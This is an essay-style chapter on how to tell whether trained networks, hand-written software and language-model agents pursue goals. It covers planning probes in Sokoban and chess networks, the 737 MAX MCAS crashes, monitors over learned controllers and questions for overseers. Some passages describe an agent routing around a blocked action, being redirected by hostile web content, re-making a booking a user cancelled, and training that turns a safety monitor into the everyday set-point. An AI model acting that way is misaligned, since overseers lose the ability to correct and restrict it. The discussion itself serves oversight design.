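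The most common failing was taking too few measurements. Every model measured a block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. Long conversations can make language models less accurate, but that did not fully explain the results, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

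Everitt and colleagues also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The first message improved its results somewhat, and the second made them worse. Telling the model that its answer doesn't matter is a little like devaluation, because it lowers the stated value of success without retraining. But the model might have treated it as an instruction to make less effort.

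A low score does not show that a model lacks goals. Developers may have trained it to give short answers and finish quickly, and a model that pursued those aims well would measure too few blocks. The method also needs tasks that divide cleanly into parts, and it assumes a model uses its full ability on the short ones. All four tasks involved stacking blocks, and the models are now old. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the problem of ability in a grid world and also examines the model's internal activity.

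### How far behaviour can predict behaviour

An observer who has seen everything an agent did in one setting may still be unable to predict what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much such an observer can know in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume the agent has a model of the world and takes the action that is best according to this model. They also assume the model is correct about what each action leads to in the original setting, and that the observer can see how successful each action was.

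In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two in every five of the original patients already had that blood pressure. Treatment A worked for one of those two, and B worked for both. The other three had a different blood pressure, so their records don't show how the treatments would work after the drug had changed it. There are two extreme possibilities:

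- B works for all three and A for none. B then helps five patients in five and A helps one, a difference of 0.8 in B's favour.
- A works for all three and B for none. A then helps four in five and B helps two, a difference of 0.4 in A's favour.

The AI could believe either of these, or something in between, and would have behaved exactly the same so far, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If four in five patients had already had that blood pressure, and A worked for two of those four while B worked for all of them, B would help at least four in five patients overall and A at most three in five. The observer would then know that the AI would not choose A.

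Bellot and colleagues proved a general version of this condition. They also proved that if the AI is told that something about its patients will change, but not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision. Observing the AI in several settings narrows the range of possible decisions, as does knowing more about the new setting.

The range widens if the agent has learned a substitute for the intended goal, as the CoinRun agents did. In one version of the example, the medical AI pursues its own measure of health, which indicates health in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure does. The AI might then prefer A by up to 0.64 instead of 0.4. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, past behaviour gives no information about the AI's preference.

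Determinism makes the observer's task harder in one respect. The calculations require data on what follows every possible decision, but a fully deterministic agent always makes the same decision in the same situation. Some of these data will be missing unless the agent tried other options before settling on a policy. That limits what the observer can learn about the agent, but it is not evidence that the agent has no goals.

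The results also cannot establish that an agent has goals, because Bellot and colleagues assume from the start that it chooses actions by their expected outcomes. An agent acting from a stored habit could make the same choices in the original setting and keep making them in the new one, whatever they led to.

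## Inspecting trained networks for goals and plans

An agent that pursues an outcome and an agent that follows a stored habit may behave identically in every setting anyone has observed, but researchers can still look inside them. If having a goal is a matter of mechanism, the agent that pursues an outcome should have an internal state that represents that outcome. It should use this state to choose its actions, and altering the state should redirect its behaviour.

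### A thermostat's dial

A thermostat's set-point clearly guides its switching, because the device compares every reading with thresholds above and below the set-point. Changing the set-point, for example to 23 °C, also changes the thermostat's behaviour accordingly. It is less clear whether the set-point represents a warm room or is just a value that affects a switch.

One reason to say that the dial's position stands for an outcome is that it predicts where the temperature will end up. Another is that it can differ from the facts, as a goal should be able to. The dial stays at 23 °C while the room is still at 18 °C, or when the boiler has broken. As the thermostat above the radiator showed, the dial more plausibly stands for the sensor's temperature than the room's.

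Dennett, however, points out that the same mechanism could control the water in a tank. A thermostat also uses its set-point only for comparison with the current reading, whereas a person's idea of a warm room can lead them to light a fire, buy fuel or put off visiting a relative with a draughty house.

Researchers who study networks mostly use the weaker standard for having an internal goal, which is whether a network's internal activity predicts what it will do or bring about. The thermostat's dial meets that standard. A stricter standard, which also requires the internal state to take part in other reasoning, would exclude the thermostat, but it would also exclude the small network that replaced the thermostat if that network has learned only two thresholds. Requiring an internal goal therefore doesn't automatically favour learned systems.

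### Plans in a box-pushing game

The clearest example of a plan inside a trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that learns the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game or search procedure. The version that later researchers studied has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It solves more levels with extra time before it starts, as a planner would, but a large collection of rules of thumb might conceivably also improve with extra time.

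In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a trained network. They say a system plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts, which is more than a thermostat does. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a piece of information from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and another predicted whether the player would step onto it and from where.

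These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Their predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. In some levels, the predicted route changed from a shorter one that was blocked to a longer one that worked. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which suggests that the network used the time to improve its plan.

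To test whether the plans affected the moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They then changed its activity so that the network represented the squares on the short route as never used and the first step of the long route as planned. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, in 200 levels of each kind.

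| What the researchers altered | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, using random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, using random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a network of the same design makes its plans. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one number for every square. In 59 of them, which the paper calls path channels, the numbers encode future moves. For example, a high number in a "right" channel can mean that a box on that square will go right.

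When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues could also change the network's next move. Editing the channels for box movements worked in 86.3% of cases. Editing the channels for the player's movements worked in 53.2%, partly because those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. Edits based on a probe for the player's movements worked in only 20.7%, which the researchers attribute to probes also picking up activity that accompanies the plan without contributing to it.

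The network builds routes step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it if it leads to a dead end. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. In one level, the researchers forced the numbers at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through it.

The network's preferences do not quite match its reward. In training it received 10 points for finishing a level and lost 0.1 for every step, so shorter solutions scored higher, but the path channels do not record a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that one joins up first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one. They conclude that the network pursues a learned goal by internal planning, and that this goal differs harmlessly from the one it was trained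 on.

The route experiments are better evidence that the network has a plan than that it represents the goal separately. They changed how the network got the boxes to the targets, but the boxes still ended up there. A more direct test for a goal representation would make the network represent a target on an empty square and check whether it pushes a box there. The place to intervene is probably the channels that mark the targets, since the backward routes start from the targets.

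A system doesn't need training to plan this way. Searching from both ends is a well-known method, and a programmer could write a Sokoban player that stores its routes in grids and erases dead ends. Editing those grids would redirect the player just as reliably.

### Chess moves found and discarded

Earlier evidence of looking ahead came from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a trained network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network scores every legal move in a single pass. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker network did not.

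Jenner and colleagues used a probe to predict the player's second move in chess puzzles from a chess-playing network's activity before the first move. The probe was 92% accurate, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. The researchers then replaced the activity on one square with activity from a slightly different position. When that was the square where the second move would land, the effect was equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The network therefore uses information about a future move to choose the present one. But the researchers had picked puzzles that call for looking ahead, and they did not test whether the network compares several lines of play.

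Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network sometimes identifies a winning move and then discards it. For each layer, they worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer but not in the final output. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

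The network still looked ahead in these cases. A probe could read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. A second output of the network estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of the discarded cases this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose.

The network seems to miss the winning move in these puzzles because its last layers favour safe play, while the winning line involved giving up material in 87.3% of them. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activity near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

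The training objective did not favor caution in these positions. The network learns to imitate the results of the engine's search, and when the researchers ran that search on the puzzles, it put 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. They suggest that playing safe is a sensible habit in ordinary games and that the network carries it over to rare positions where it is wrong. The complete engine finds the winning moves if its search runs long enough, so in these positions it needs the search procedure that people wrote as well as the trained network.

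This is awkward for a mechanistic account of goals, because the network has a state that represents the winning line, but that state has only some influence on the move and does not decide it. In one puzzle, the network gave the winning move a final probability of 5.8%, and blocking a single connection involved in looking ahead reduced it to 1.0%. Whether the network is pursuing the win in such a position depends on how much influence an internal goal needs to have, and I know of no principled threshold.

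### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines tests of behaviour with probes. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, a text drawing of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square by the shortest route, one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares a side and ranged from open floors to mazes. The share of moves on a shortest path fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 84.1% on grids of 11 squares a side and 78.7% on the largest. It also fell from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

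Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one past a useless key, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without a key. The researchers suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, part of its behaviour came from an association unrelated to the goal it had been given.

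The model writes out some reasoning before each move, so the researchers probed its activity before and after that reasoning. One probe was used to predict what was in a given square, another the distance to the goal, and a third the next moves.

| What the probe read | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a square, accuracy | 75% | 60% |
| Distance to the goal, average error | 3.16 steps | 2.67 steps |
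| Next move, accuracy | 41.5% | 66.5% |

The map that the probe recovered usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at locating walls. Random guessing would get the next move right 25% of the time and the next five moves all right about 0.1% of the time. Before the model reasoned, the probe got all five right in 7.3% of cases, which was better than it did afterward. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier for the probe to read, but the surroundings and longer plan harder.

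Being able to read information from a system does not show that the system uses it. The thermostat in the model house runs the heating longer in colder weather, so someone could work out the outdoor temperature by averaging its one bit of memory over a day, although the thermostat never uses that average.

The researchers therefore tried altering the model's activity. They paired grids that differed in the position of the model or the goal and called for different moves, then inserted activity from one grid while the model worked on the other. Inserting it into a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Inserting it into all layers at once changed the move, both when they did so at the text describing the grid and when they did so just before the answer. But replacing all the activity for the grid's description is much like showing the model the other grid, so we learn little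 from it about where a goal might be. The information may be spread over many layers, which would make it harder to alter than the plans in the Sokoban networks.

The researchers also checked the model's mistakes against the blurred map and found that, on average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate. They take this as a sign that many mistakes came from poor information, not from a lack of goal-directedness. The support is modest, because two of the four directions often lead closer to a goal, so a wrong move can easily fit an inaccurate map by luck. The true grid also matched the model's moves better than the blurred map did at every grid size.

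### Classifiers for goal-directedness

A more ambitious idea is to train a classifier that detects goal-directedness in general, without looking for a particular goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from the thought that if only a few situations carry any reward, a system has to look far ahead to reach them. They call such a reward sparse, and a reward spread over every situation dense. One of their scores for a policy is

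G = P(policy | sparse reward) / P(policy | dense reward) = p / (1 − p)

Here p is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the policy came from a sparse reward, assuming both kinds are equally common. If p is 0.8, the score is 4.

To apply this to a language model, they trained copies of Llama 2 further on maths problems. Every token counted towards the training error for the dense copies, but only one or ten randomly chosen tokens in each text did for the sparse copies. A classifier given the models' internal activity distinguished the two kinds with more than 70% accuracy, even when it had been trained on a different set of maths problems.

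The labels are very little evidence about goals, however, because they record how many tokens counted in training. Both kinds of model were learning to predict the text of maths solutions, and nobody had shown independently that the sparse copies were more goal-directed than the dense ones. The sparse copies also got much less feedback from each text, and the classifier may have detected only that difference.

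Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no reliable independent standard for checking their classifiers. In one test that went badly, they took policies trained on a simple taxi game and changed 70 to 80 actions in each so that the taxi got stuck in loops. Classifiers based on the policies gave these broken versions about the same scores as the originals.

### Success without a plan

Some networks succeed at a task without anything like a plan. Sandmann and colleagues contrast their chess results with work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found in 2025 that neural networks can do arithmetic by combining many rules of thumb instead of using one general method. A network could get 226 + 68 right, for example, if one part of it indicated that the answer ends in 4 and another that it is a little below 300. Neither part would need to represent a goal or compare ways of reaching it.

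The structure of residual networks is another reason to expect them to learn rules of thumb. Each layer in these networks adds to a running result, and Xu and Rivera cite research suggesting that training mostly adjusts short paths through the layers. That would make it hard to learn the long chain of steps that a search needs. It is evidently possible, though, because Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a residual network trained on Sokoban. Theorems about competent agents are also compatible with rules of thumb, since they show that a policy encodes a model of its surroundings, not that the system plans with it.

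Training adjusts a network according to its outputs, so any internal arrangement that produces good enough outputs can survive. Two thresholds are enough to control a boiler, and a direct mapping from each position and destination to a move is enough for a drone on a 10 × 10 grid. Sokoban has far too many positions for a network to store an answer for each, and a network trained on it learned to plan. The chess network learned to look ahead, but it also learned a tendency toward cautious moves that sometimes overrides the result. We can't tell which of these arrangements a system has just from knowing that it was trained.

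## Deployed systems that combine written rules and learned parts

Many machines in use combine trained networks with hand-written code, and the hand-written parts may also need watching for goals. One of the Boeing 737 MAX's control systems, for example, had no learned part, yet it repeatedly undid what the pilots did.

### The software that pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found during design that they tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing's remedy included MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian committee that investigated the first crash, MCAS also made the aircraft handle enough like its predecessor that pilots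 needed no simulator training.

MCAS activated when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were up, and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. It then moved the stabiliser to lower the nose, and moved it back once the angle had fallen far enough. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on their control wheels, which they normally use to trim the aircraft so that it holds its attitude without effort. But using the switches also reset MCAS, which gave another nose-down command if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later. Boeing had assumed that pilots would always trim the aircraft fully.

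The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on any flight, and it used only the sensor on its own side.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor of Lion Air flight 610 read about 21° higher than the right one, probably because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes what followed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds after they finished, MCAS gave another command. It did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered every command, but the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

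A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They cut the power to the stabiliser's motor after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations. When the captain restored the power, the problem came back almost immediately, so he cut it again and they flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59° higher than the right one. This crew also cut power to the electric trim, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. Half a minute before the crash they briefly used the electric trim again, apparently after restoring the power. Five seconds later MCAS gave another nose-down command. All 157 people on board died. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributes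 the crash to repeated MCAS commands caused by the faulty sensor data, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. AeroInside also reports that the NTSB contested the report.

### Was MCAS pursuing a goal?

An engineer with the specification can explain each of these movements without mentioning a goal. But MCAS was also a feedback controller, since it measured an angle and acted to reduce the sensor's reading of it, just as the thermostat above the radiator controls the temperature of its sensor and not of the room. If the threshold had been 10°, a sensor reading 21° too high would have stayed above it until the true angle fell to −11°. Describing MCAS as trying to lower the reading explains why it kept issuing commands. KNKT uses similar language when it writes that, even if the crew counter every activation, "the MCAS software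 continues to work against them".

However, this description also leads to a wrong prediction. A system that was trying to lower the reading would presumably keep pushing if the pilots did nothing. MCAS gave one command and could not give another until it was reset. Because the reading was stuck above the threshold, only the pilots' use of the trim switches could reset it. KNKT lists leaving those switches alone as one of three ways the crew could have recovered. An engineer who knows about the reset can therefore predict MCAS's behavior better from Dennett's design stance than from the intentional stance.

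The pilots did not know about MCAS. Boeing had proposed leaving it out of the flight manual, reasoning that it worked automatically in the background and that existing procedures covered its failures. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), agreed. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft has a section titled "A Plan to Downplay MCAS". Even a rough description in terms of beliefs and goals would have helped the crews. If they had known that software believed the nose was too high and would push it down again whenever they stopped trimming, they would have had a reason to disconnect the software instead of countering each push.

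Thinking of MCAS as just a rule also makes it natural to assess one activation at a time. KNKT found that Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would trim out each command. The NTSB reported that when Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not face the shaking control column and conflicting speed readings that the same fault causes.

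Repeated commands were much more dangerous than single ones because each started from wherever the stabiliser already was. The stabiliser could move at most 4.2° in the nose-down direction. Boeing originally limited each command to 0.6°, so moving it that far from zero would have taken seven uncorrected commands. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5°, and two were enough. Partial corrections only delayed reaching the maximum. If the crew undid 2° of every 2.5° push, successive pushes would take the stabiliser to 2.5°, 3°, 3.5° and 4°, and the fifth would take it to 4.2°.

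This danger does not depend on whether MCAS had a goal, but nobody could find it by reading the rule for one activation. Someone had to work through how the rule would operate with a faulty sensor and pilots who trimmed too little, just as researchers had to check the lists of drone moves together with a model of the grid.

### Written search with learned evaluation

In a hybrid system, the parts that act, the parts that measure progress and the place where the target is stored can all be different. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined a search procedure that people wrote with networks that learned from games. One network suggested moves, and another estimated who would win from a given position. The search tried out sequences of moves and gave each possible next move a score. In simplified form, this was

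score = average value found so far + P / (1 + N)

P is how strongly the first network suggests the move, and N is how often the search has tried it. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and untried moves have a value of 0. The network wrongly gives a poor move a P of 0.6 and an excellent one only 0.1. The search starts with the poor move and finds only even positions, worth 0. After six tries the poor move's score is 0.6/7 = 0.09, so the search switches to the excellent move, which still scores 0.1. If that move leads to a position worth 0.8, its score rises to 0.8 + 0.1/2 = 0.85, and the search concentrates on it.

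The search can correct a bad move that the first network would have played on its own. Without the networks, the search would need much cruder ways of choosing and judging positions. The whole program therefore handles misleading positions better than any of its parts.

AlphaGo's target, winning, was stored in two places. The written code scored finished games, while the second network's weights were used to estimate the chance of winning under the rules used in training. If tournament organisers changed the number of points White gets for moving second, a programmer could update the scoring code in one line. But until engineers retrained the network, it would keep evaluating positions under the old rule, so the two parts of the program would have slightly different targets.

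### A learned controller with a fixed monitor

Engineers who don't trust a learned controller can add a monitor, a short hand-written program that checks each action before it is taken and switches to a simpler controller if the action looks unsafe. In the model house, a network could run the heating as cheaply as possible while a monitor keeps the house between 16 and 24 °C, with the 19/21 °C thermostat as the fallback.

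The thermostat can do this job as long as it is between −11 and 21 °C outside. The next temperature is 0.9 times the present one plus 0.1 times the outdoor one, plus 3 °C if the heating is on. The thermostat never has the heating off below 19 °C or on above 21 °C, so only four extreme cases need checking:

- Off at 19 °C, with −11 °C outside: 17.1 − 1.1 = 16 °C
- On at 16 °C, with −11 °C outside: 14.4 − 1.1 + 3 = 16.3 °C
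- On at 21 °C, with 21 °C outside: 18.9 + 2.1 + 3 = 24 °C
- Off at 24 °C, with 21 °C outside: 21.6 + 2.1 = 23.7 °C

At every step, the monitor calculates the temperature that the network's output would produce, and uses the thermostat's output instead if that temperature is outside the limits of 16 to 24 °C. A house that starts within these limits therefore stays within them whatever the network does, so people can rely on this guarantee without understanding the network.

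The guarantee depends on the model of the house. If someone opens a window and the house loses 0.15 of the indoor-outdoor temperature difference at each step, the thermostat may have the heating off when it is 19 °C inside and −5 °C outside, and the house would then fall to 15.4 °C at the next step. A badly placed sensor would also defeat the guarantee, because the proof is about the sensor's reading.

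This system has two targets. The monitor stores the temperature limits and compares each predicted temperature with them. Any target of saving energy is in the network's weights, and the network may contain nothing that compares results with it. If the network leaves the heating off during an unusual frost, correcting the mistake takes both the monitor, which detects the problem but has no heating rule, and the thermostat, which has the rule but cannot take control by itself. The thermostat alone would keep the house just as safe, so the reason for the more complicated design is the network's lower energy bill.

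Training the network can also change what a fixed monitor does. If engineers train the network with the monitor in place, and penalise the network only for heating it orders itself, the network can get the best score by never ordering any. The monitor will then turn on the heating whenever the house is about to fall below 16 °C, so its emergency limit becomes the everyday set-point.

### A language model in a loop

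The travel agent that has to get someone to London by noon could consist of a frozen language model and a script of a few dozen lines. The script stores the task and a record of what has happened. It sends both to the model, which outputs an action, such as looking up trains. The script carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again.

Without the script, the model would write one reply and receive no information that the railway had cancelled the train. The script can record the cancellation, but it needs the model to choose what to do next. The script stores the target as a line of text, and the model compares progress with that line each time it reads the record. Changing "London" to "Leeds" there redirects the whole system without retraining. If the record grows too long and a badly written script deletes the oldest text, including the task, the agent loses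 its goal even though the model's weights haven't changed.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) similarly distinguishes a model that turns prompts into responses from an agent that puts the model in a persistent loop. In Foster's words, "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Foster's examples of programs that are not agents include a Kubernetes operator, which compares the actual state of a group of computers with a desired state and applies known corrections. Foster says the operator only executes a policy its developer fixed in advance, whereas a language-model agent generates a course of action after receiving its goal.

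The operator also has a goal on the feedback account, since it keeps reducing the difference between the actual and desired states. Foster's distinction is more convincing if it is about the range of possible responses. An operator can make only the corrections its developer listed, while the travel agent might book a coach if there are no trains, even if nobody had thought of coaches. Foster acknowledges that the model is a fixed function while in use. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* argues that a system can have a model, memory, tools and goals without being an agent, because agency depends on how the parts are organised. The script that deletes its own task is a simple example.

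### What an overseer should ask

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People who want to stay in control must be able to change their goals. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and subsystems whose goals fit their own. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, as the pilots of the two aircraft did. It makes no difference whether a person wrote a subsystem's rules or training produced them. For an overseer, asking whether a system is rule-based is therefore less useful than asking:

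- What does the whole system hold steady?
- Who can change the target?
- What does the system do when someone opposes it?
- How much authority does it have?
- Does retraining or redesign belong to the loop?

The travel agent's task is to get the traveller there by noon, but the outcome the system keeps working toward also depends on when the script stops. To save money, a programmer might end the run as soon as the model reports a confirmed booking. If the railway cancels the train an hour later, the system won't respond. This version of the agent secures a ticket but doesn't ensure that the traveller arrives on time. An overseer can discover this by simulating one cancellation before the booking and another after it.

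The traveller or the programmer can change the destination by typing a new one. Other people may also be able to change it, because the model reads the task together with text from websites, and Foster lists redirection by hostile content among the recurring failures of such agents. Changing the target is different from stopping the system. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* separates the authority to act for someone, which that person can revoke, from the power to shut an agent down, which may belong to the company that runs it. The pilots of the 737 MAX could not change MCAS's threshold, but they could cut the power to the motor.

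A system may repeat an action after someone undoes it. If the traveller cancels a booking by hand without changing the task, the model may detect that the booking is missing and make it again, much as MCAS undid the pilots' trimming. Editing the task or stopping the script would be a more reliable way to prevent this. Similarly, if a fixed restriction blocks one action, a learned agent may look for another way to finish its task. An overseer should therefore test both whether the restriction works and what the agent does after being blocked.

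The script might reject any booking over £150. Like the limit of 2.5° on each MCAS command, this restricts single actions but not their total, so ten bookings could cost £1,500. A spending limit for the whole trip would be safer, provided it is in the script, where the model cannot raise it by writing a different reply. Software's authority also depends on what people can do while it acts, so its authority can increase even if its range of movement does not. Pulling back on a 737's control column normally interrupts nose-down trim, but Boeing disabled this function while MCAS was active so that MCAS could move the stabiliser against the pilot's pull.

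The model's weights do not change during a trip, so retraining is not part of the loop that responds to a cancelled train, but it may be part of a slower one. If the company trains its next model on records of past trips and rewards punctual arrivals, the new model could learn to book two trains in case one is cancelled, although nobody wrote that rule. Under one formal test, every system counts as adaptive once the process that created it is included, but an overseer also needs to know how fast that process works. For example, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered pilots to follow a revised procedure and told Boeing to address the software. The second crash came just over four months after the first, before Boeing had finished the software changes.

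### What written rules still offer

People can read written rules and sometimes prove what they will do, which helps an overseer even if the rules amount to a goal. Once investigators knew how MCAS worked, they could trace the repeated commands to the five-second reset, and engineers could change that part. The *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) describes the changes. MCAS now uses both sensors, activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column. A separate monitor shuts down faulty stabiliser commands from the computers. According to Boeing, MCAS does not activate if the sensors disagree by 5.5° or more with the flaps up.

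Engineers can check each of these changes in the code and in flight tests. If a trained network had produced the same nose-down commands, they could have added examples of faulty sensors to its training, but good results on those examples would not have proved that the network would never repeat the commands in another situation.

A readable rule helps only if the right people read it and compare it with the right requirement. The 737 MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. KNKT reports that the software gave this warning only if the airline had bought an optional display, which about 20% of airlines had. Boeing found the mistake in 2017, a few months after the first deliveries. It decided that the mistake did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020. Lion Air had not bought the display, so its pilots got no warning. KNKT also found that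 Boeing had not updated a safety document after raising the limit on MCAS commands from 0.6° to 2.5°, so some of the FAA's specialists may not have known about the change.

A system's size also affects how easily it can be checked. A person can check the thermostat with four sums, but hardly anyone could read the 9,757-node tree that VIPER made for the running robot. Some learned controllers are small or simple enough to verify, such as the drone networks and the tree for simplified Pong. But nobody can test a language model on every record that a trip to London might produce. A company that needs a guarantee about the travel agent's spending therefore has to put the limit in the script and verify that every payment goes through the script.

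## How laws and courts treat rule-based systems

In the European Union, an overseer's legal duties can depend on whether people wrote a system's rules. Most of the EU's AI Act applies only to products that count as AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), an AI system runs on a machine, works with some autonomy, has explicit or implicit objectives, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. It need not keep learning after its release, so a frozen network can qualify.

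According to the European Commission's online text of *Recital 12*, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, the Act's definition of an AI system should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons [human beings] to automatically execute operations". The recital excludes these systems because they do not infer. They may still have objectives, so the exclusion does not turn the common view of thermostats and trained networks into law, even though it resembles that view.

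### What counts as inference

CEDPO's *How to define an AI System under the AI Act*, a paper from a group of European data protection organisations, dates the first version of the guidelines to 6 February 2025. The Commission formally adopted them that July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

The European Commission defines explicit objectives as goals that a developer encodes directly, such as a function to minimise. Implicit objectives "may be deduced from the behaviour or underlying assumptions of the system", which is close to a behavioural account of goals. The Commission also separates a system's objectives from its intended purpose, the use its provider has in mind. For a thermostat mounted above a radiator, the objective is a steady sensor reading and the purpose is a warm room.

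The Commission counts a system as inferring if developers built it with machine learning or with "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which need not involve training. The second group includes search and optimisation methods, as well as expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. An early medical program that drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms counts as AI, even though people wrote all its rules.

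This is hard to reconcile with recital 12. One could reply that an expert system goes beyond its rules by combining them, while the thermostat only carries out the rules it has. For example, if one rule links fever and a stiff neck to possible meningitis, and another recommends an urgent test for possible meningitis, the program can recommend the test for a feverish patient with a stiff neck, though nobody wrote that rule.

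But the European Commission excludes a chess program that uses minimax, a hand-written method that looks ahead assuming each player will choose the best move. Such a program also combines rules to reach results that nobody wrote down. The Commission points out that the program needs no prior learning from data, but neither does an expert system. Elsewhere the Commission mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the medical programs it counts as AI.

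Other exclusions depend on how well a system performs or how long people have used its method. A program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average is too simple to count. Established optimisation methods are also excluded, even when machine learning speeds them up, and many years of use is a sign that a method does only basic data processing. These would be poor tests for goals, since a program does not lose a goal when its method becomes familiar.

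Lawyers complained in Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) that the guidelines' examples seemed to lack "an obvious underlying logic". The Commission itself warns against applying the definition of an AI system mechanically.

### Three systems under the definition

The table shows how the definition would probably apply to the 19/21 °C thermostat, a hand-written planner that searches for a route to a given destination, and the heating system that combines a trained network with a hand-written monitor.

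| | Thermostat | Route planner | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without a person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has an objective | Yes, implicit | Yes, explicit | Yes, both kinds |
| Infers how to generate outputs | No | Doubtful | Yes, through the network |
| AI system | No | Doubtful | Yes |

The thermostat falls outside the definition only because it does not infer. It switches the boiler by itself, its output affects a physical environment, and anyone can work out its objective from its behaviour. The same reasoning would probably exclude the 737 MAX's MCAS, so a system outside the definition is not necessarily safe.

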